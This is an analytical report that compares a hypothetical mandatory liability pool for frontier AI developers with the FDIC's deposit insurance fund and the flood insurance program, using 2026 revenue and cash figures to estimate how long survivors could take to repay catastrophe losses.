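The FDIC's fund recovered under conditions that AI developers would only partly meet. Some developers have plenty of cash and fast-growing revenue. But there are very few developers, they earn little profit or lose money, and a catastrophe could cost more than the survivors' annual revenue. No published study appears to have compared an AI pool with the bank fund in this way, so the comparison and calculations below are inferences. The figures for developers come from a securities filing and press reports of late 2026.

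### A handful of payers

About 8,000 banks paid into the FDIC's fund in 2009. The 489 banks that failed from 2008 to 2013 were roughly 6 percent of the total, and healthy banks took over most of their deposits. The fund could therefore lose hundreds of members and still keep most of its income.

An AI pool would have perhaps three main members. In the opinion article *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated frontier models until recently, and argues that OpenAI is now falling behind. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also describes a two-company race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI.

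The failure of one such company could remove half of the pool's revenue. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $81 billion. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). On these figures, Anthropic has 62 percent of the two companies' combined revenue. Parekh's higher estimate for OpenAI, about $70 billion, would lower Anthropic's share to 54 percent. Google's AI revenue is harder to isolate because Google sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services.

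The developers in turn depend on a few customers. Xu (许), in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, cites data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, showing that 1 percent of customers provide 80 percent of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from businesses. According to Anthropic's prospectus, two customers accounted for almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025. A few customers' purchasing decisions after an accident could therefore change a pool's income considerably.

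Customers might move from the failed developer to its rivals, as depositors moved from failed banks to healthy ones. The survivors would then take over the failed company's revenue, and the pool would lose nothing. This seems plausible if one company's carelessness caused the accident. But if the accident exposed a weakness that all advanced models share, customers might leave the survivors too.

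### Cash and profits

The two leading specialist developers are in very different financial condition.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Cash | $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 |
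| Spending commitments | $895 billion | About $750 billion |

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from its filing. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's quarterly results, and *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) gives its cash forecasts. Parekh gives the figure for OpenAI's commitments.

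Anthropic could pay a large bill quickly. Since September it has raised another $107 billion from its stock market listing and a private share sale, according to Pejic. But it needs much of that money for other purposes. The Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months.

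OpenAI has less capacity to contribute. In early December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Google is financially the strongest of the three. Trout concluded in 2025 that its parent company, Alphabet, could almost certainly survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, while many start-ups might not. Anthropic has since grown enough to pay that amount from its cash.

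Banks were also losing money in 2009, but their losses were likely to pass. Murton told the FDIC's board that banks' income before loan losses had generally stayed strong, and that they were doing badly because of the money they had to set aside for bad loans. When those provisions fell, profits returned. AI developers, by contrast, spend heavily on computing power and need more of it as they grow. OpenAI "remains far off from profitability," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic is closer to profitability, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

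A levy of 10 percent of revenue would have cost Anthropic $1.7 billion in the third quarter, raising its operating loss to about $2.3 billion. OpenAI would have owed $1 billion on top of its $13.5 billion loss. Both companies could have paid, but they would have used investors' money to do it.

Investors could supply far more than that. Dina reports that Anthropic's market value is about $1.4 trillion. If an accident at another company halved that value, Anthropic could still raise $45 billion by selling new shares, and the buyers would own only about 6 percent of the company. This may be the best argument that survivors could cover a very large loss, but it assumes investors would still want the shares. Trout thought OpenAI's backers might invest more after a large liability, or might rush to sell and force it into bankruptcy.

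### How long a refill would take

If surviving developers pay a fixed percentage of their revenue, the time they need is:

**years to refill = shortfall ÷ (levy rate × survivors' yearly revenue)**

Suppose an AI developer causes a catastrophe that does $125 billion of damage, the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina. Developers together earn $150 billion in revenue a year, and the company responsible earns 40 percent of it. That company fails and pays nothing, leaving the survivors with $90 billion of annual revenue. The pool has no savings, so it borrows the full $125 billion to pay victims.

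The case is hypothetical, but $150 billion is close to the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI by Parekh's estimates. The table shows how many years the survivors would need to rebuild the pool.

| Survivors' yearly revenue | 2% levy, no interest | 10% levy, no interest | 10% levy, 3% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion (they gain all the failed developer's customers) | 42 | 8 | 10 |
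| $90 billion (no change) | 69 | 14 | 18 |
| $45 billion (the accident halves their revenue) | 139 | 28 | 61 |

A 2 percent levy on the surviving developers' revenue would raise $1.8 billion a year if that revenue didn't change. At 3 percent interest, the pool would owe $3.75 billion in interest in the first year, so its debt would grow every year. Even if the survivors gained all the failed developer's customers, the levy would raise only $3 billion a year.

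The responsible developer would probably pay something before it failed. If it paid $60 billion, the shortfall would drop to $65 billion and the survivors would need about half as long to rebuild the pool.

The bank fund had much more income relative to its losses, even in 2009.

| | Bank fund in 2009 | AI pool, 10% levy | AI pool, 10% levy, revenue halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | About $56 billion | $125 billion | $125 billion |
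| Yearly income from members | About $18 billion | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Losses divided by income | About 3 | About 14 | About 28 |

The bank figures include the special assessment and the losses the FDIC booked for failures it still expected. At the end of 2009, the fund needed about $83 billion to reach its legal minimum, and regular premiums brought in about $13 billion a year. The formula gives 6.4 years, and the fund took about 6.5. The match is partly luck, because lower loss estimates shortened the recovery and growing deposits lengthened it.

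Banks paid premiums on their deposits, which grew during the crisis. A levy on AI revenue would depend on sales, which a catastrophe might reduce just when the pool needed the money.

Rapid growth would help an AI pool more than anything else. You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If the survivors in the example started at $90 billion and grew by 20 percent a year, a 10 percent levy would raise $125 billion in about 7 years and a 2 percent levy in about 15, before interest. The 10 percent levy would take about as long as the bank fund's recovery, and the 2 percent levy more than twice as long.

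Revenue may not keep growing like this even without a catastrophe. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. But EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October or November, and that its quarterly results were almost 20 percent below its own projections. A lender deciding whether to finance a pool after an accident would probably not count on the earlier growth rates.

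### Whether developers could leave

A bank can't practically leave the deposit insurance system, because few people would keep their savings in a bank that had given up its insurance. The law would have to require AI developers to belong to a pool, because their customers would have less reason to care about membership. The pool would mainly pay victims, many of whom might never have used the developer's products.

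Even then, a developer could move its operations abroad or keep its models just below the size at which the duty applied. Congress could prevent some of this by charging every company that sells advanced AI to American customers, wherever it is based.

Open-weight models would be harder to include in the pool. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so their developers may earn little revenue that the pool could levy. These models also limit how much other developers can raise prices to cover a levy. Xu cites the economist Torsten Slok, who says that business customers reduce their use of AI or switch to cheap open models when prices move even slightly. OpenAI cut the prices of two models by as much as 80 percent within three days of the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

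A high levy after a catastrophe could lead customers to switch to companies outside the pool, leaving the remaining members with a larger share of the bill. The FDIC had less reason to worry about this, because nearly every competing bank paid premiums too.

### Estimating the losses

The FDIC's loss estimates were often badly wrong, but the 140 bank failures in 2009 alone gave it plenty of new evidence to correct them and adjust premiums.

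Nobody has comparable evidence for AI catastrophes. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to decide whether they can cover a new risk. Insurers can't put a limit on the largest possible loss or estimate how often losses will occur, and they know too little about how their customers use AI. CSIS also warns that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once, because many businesses rely on the same few systems.

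The incident data that CSIS wants the government to collect would help insurers price common accidents, but could take decades to show how often a Katrina-sized disaster occurs, if it ever did.

An AI pool's balance might also fall from healthy to deeply negative in a single day, without warning. The FDIC could often book a reserve months before it had to pay a failed bank's depositors, but the accounting rule that allowed this would not let a pool book a reserve for a catastrophe that was merely possible.

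### The FDIC's tools in the AI example

A one-time levy of 10 percent of survivors' yearly revenue would raise $9 billion, or 7 percent of the $125 billion loss in the example. Raising all of it at once would take more than a year of the survivors' revenue. Survivors would also owe the money while customers were reconsidering their contracts and investors were selling stock. If the charge bankrupted a second developer, the others would have to cover that company's share as well.

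The FDIC could excuse weak banks from prepaying premiums because thousands of others still paid. If a pool of AI developers had two surviving members of equal size and excused one, the other would owe twice as much.

Prepayment would work only for developers that already had cash or could raise it. In the example, collecting three years of a 10 percent levy in advance would give the pool $27 billion. Anthropic's reserves would easily cover a payment of that size, while OpenAI would probably have to borrow or sell shares to pay its part. The pool would then receive no regular payments for three years, with $98 billion of the loss still unpaid.

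A Treasury loan could pay victims immediately, but under the FDIC's rules the levy would have to cover principal and interest. Repaying $125 billion over 30 years at 3 percent would cost $6.4 billion a year. A 10 percent levy would be enough if surviving developers kept their $90 billion of annual revenue. If the accident halved that revenue, the levy would have to be 14 percent.

The FDIC also had an advantage as a borrower that an AI pool would lack, because it could repay much of a loan by selling failed banks' assets. An AI pool that compensated victims would get at most a claim on a developer that had already run out of money. Trout notes that start-ups' assets are largely software and brands, which lose much of their value in a bankruptcy, and skilled employees, who may leave.

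### The flood insurance debt

The National Flood Insurance Program is an example of a government insurer that borrowed more than its policyholders can repay. Run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), it sells flood insurance to property owners and borrows from the Treasury when claims exceed its funds. The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2025) explains that Congress never designed the program to save enough for truly extreme events. Only current and future policyholders are responsible for repaying the debt, much as surviving banks were responsible for refilling the FDIC's fund.

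The program borrowed fairly small amounts for most of its history, and it had no debt in 2003. Then Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma struck in 2005.

| | Debt to the Treasury |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | $0.2 billion |
| September 2006 | $16.9 billion |
| September 2013, after Hurricane Sandy | $24.0 billion |
| September 2017 | $30.4 billion |
| November 1, 2017, after Congress cancelled $16 billion | $14.4 billion |
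| December 2017 | $20.5 billion |
| March 2025 | $22.5 billion |

Congress had previously responded to large losses by raising the National Flood Insurance Program's borrowing limit. In September 2017 the program's debt reached the $30.4 billion limit while claims from Hurricane Harvey and two other storms were still arriving. This time Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt so that the program could borrow again. FEMA's *FIMA Watermark FY18 Q1* (2020) describes the cancellation as recognition that the program "was not designed to handle catastrophic events."

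GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2017) judged that FEMA was unlikely to collect enough in premiums to repay what it then owed. The Congressional Budget Office's *The National Flood Insurance Program* (2017) found that premiums for policies in effect in August 2016 were $1.4 billion below expected costs. With that shortfall, the program could not expect to have money left over to repay its debt.

From 2005 to early 2025, the program paid $2.82 billion in principal and $6.17 billion in interest. At that pace, it would need more than 150 years to repay the debt left after the cancellation.

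The flood program's main problem was that its premiums were too low for its losses. It did not lack payers, since it has far more policyholders than the FDIC has banks. The program could have charged more, but GAO warned that some property owners might be unable to afford higher premiums and others might drop their insurance. An AI pool could face the same difficulty if a high levy drove customers to companies outside it.

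The comparison with flood insurance is imperfect because Congress kept many flood premiums low to help homeowners and might be less generous to companies worth more than a trillion dollars. AI revenue could also grow much faster than flood premiums. But a Treasury loan to an AI pool would create the same temptation to lend first and decide later who would ultimately pay.

### Making the pool easier to refill

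One way to address these problems is to collect money before a loss. A 2 percent levy on all $150 billion of revenue in the example would raise $3 billion a year, including payments from the developer that later failed. After ten years the pool would have $30 billion plus interest, about a quarter of the loss. If the catastrophe came in the third year, the pool would have at most $9 billion. Advance collection therefore works best for moderate losses or for pools that have gone many years without a large loss.

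A pool could also use some of its early income to buy protection from other insurers. In January 2017, the flood program bought coverage for 26 percent of losses between $4 billion and $8 billion from a single flood. Hurricane Harvey's claims exceeded $9 billion that year, so the program received the full $1.04 billion. This paid for little more than a tenth of the claims, but policyholders did not have to repay it.

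A pool could also include cloud and chip companies, which receive much of the money that developers earn. Most of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is for computing and infrastructure. Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were highly profitable and each had yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A yearly levy of 1 percent on companies with $1 trillion of combined revenue would raise $125 billion in 12.5 years, before interest.

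The suppliers would object that they do not decide how a model behaves. The objection is stronger for a chip company, which may know little about how customers use its products, than for a cloud company, which can cut off a dangerous customer. Suppliers would probably pass some of the cost back to developers through higher prices. The pool would still gain payers that could survive a collapse in AI sales because they have other businesses.

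A charge on businesses that use AI would have thousands of payers, as the bank fund does. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye, so a charge on AI purchases would not raise much more than a charge on the developers. These businesses already carry a good deal of the risk. CSIS notes that contracts limit the developers' liability to customers, while insurers are starting to exclude AI from those customers' policies.

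Capping the pool's coverage would change the arithmetic most. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of commercial coverage. If an AI pool's coverage were capped at that amount, the survivors in the example could refill it in a little over two years with a 10 percent levy, or in four and a half if their revenue halved. Even a 2 percent levy would refill it in about 11 years if revenue were unchanged. The Treasury could lend to such a pool and reasonably expect repayment.

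The cap would leave $105 billion of the damage in the example unpaid. Victims would bear that loss unless the government covered it. For the worst disasters, no levy on developers could cover all the damage. At $9 billion a year, surviving developers would need almost 1,800 years to pay the $16 trillion that COVID-19 is estimated to have cost the United States.

The government could openly accept this risk and charge developers for it in advance, as Trout has proposed. The charge would not cover a disaster on that scale, but taxpayers would receive something for the guarantee. With flood insurance, Congress accepted part of the cost only when the program could no longer borrow enough to pay its claims, in 2017, twelve years after Katrina.
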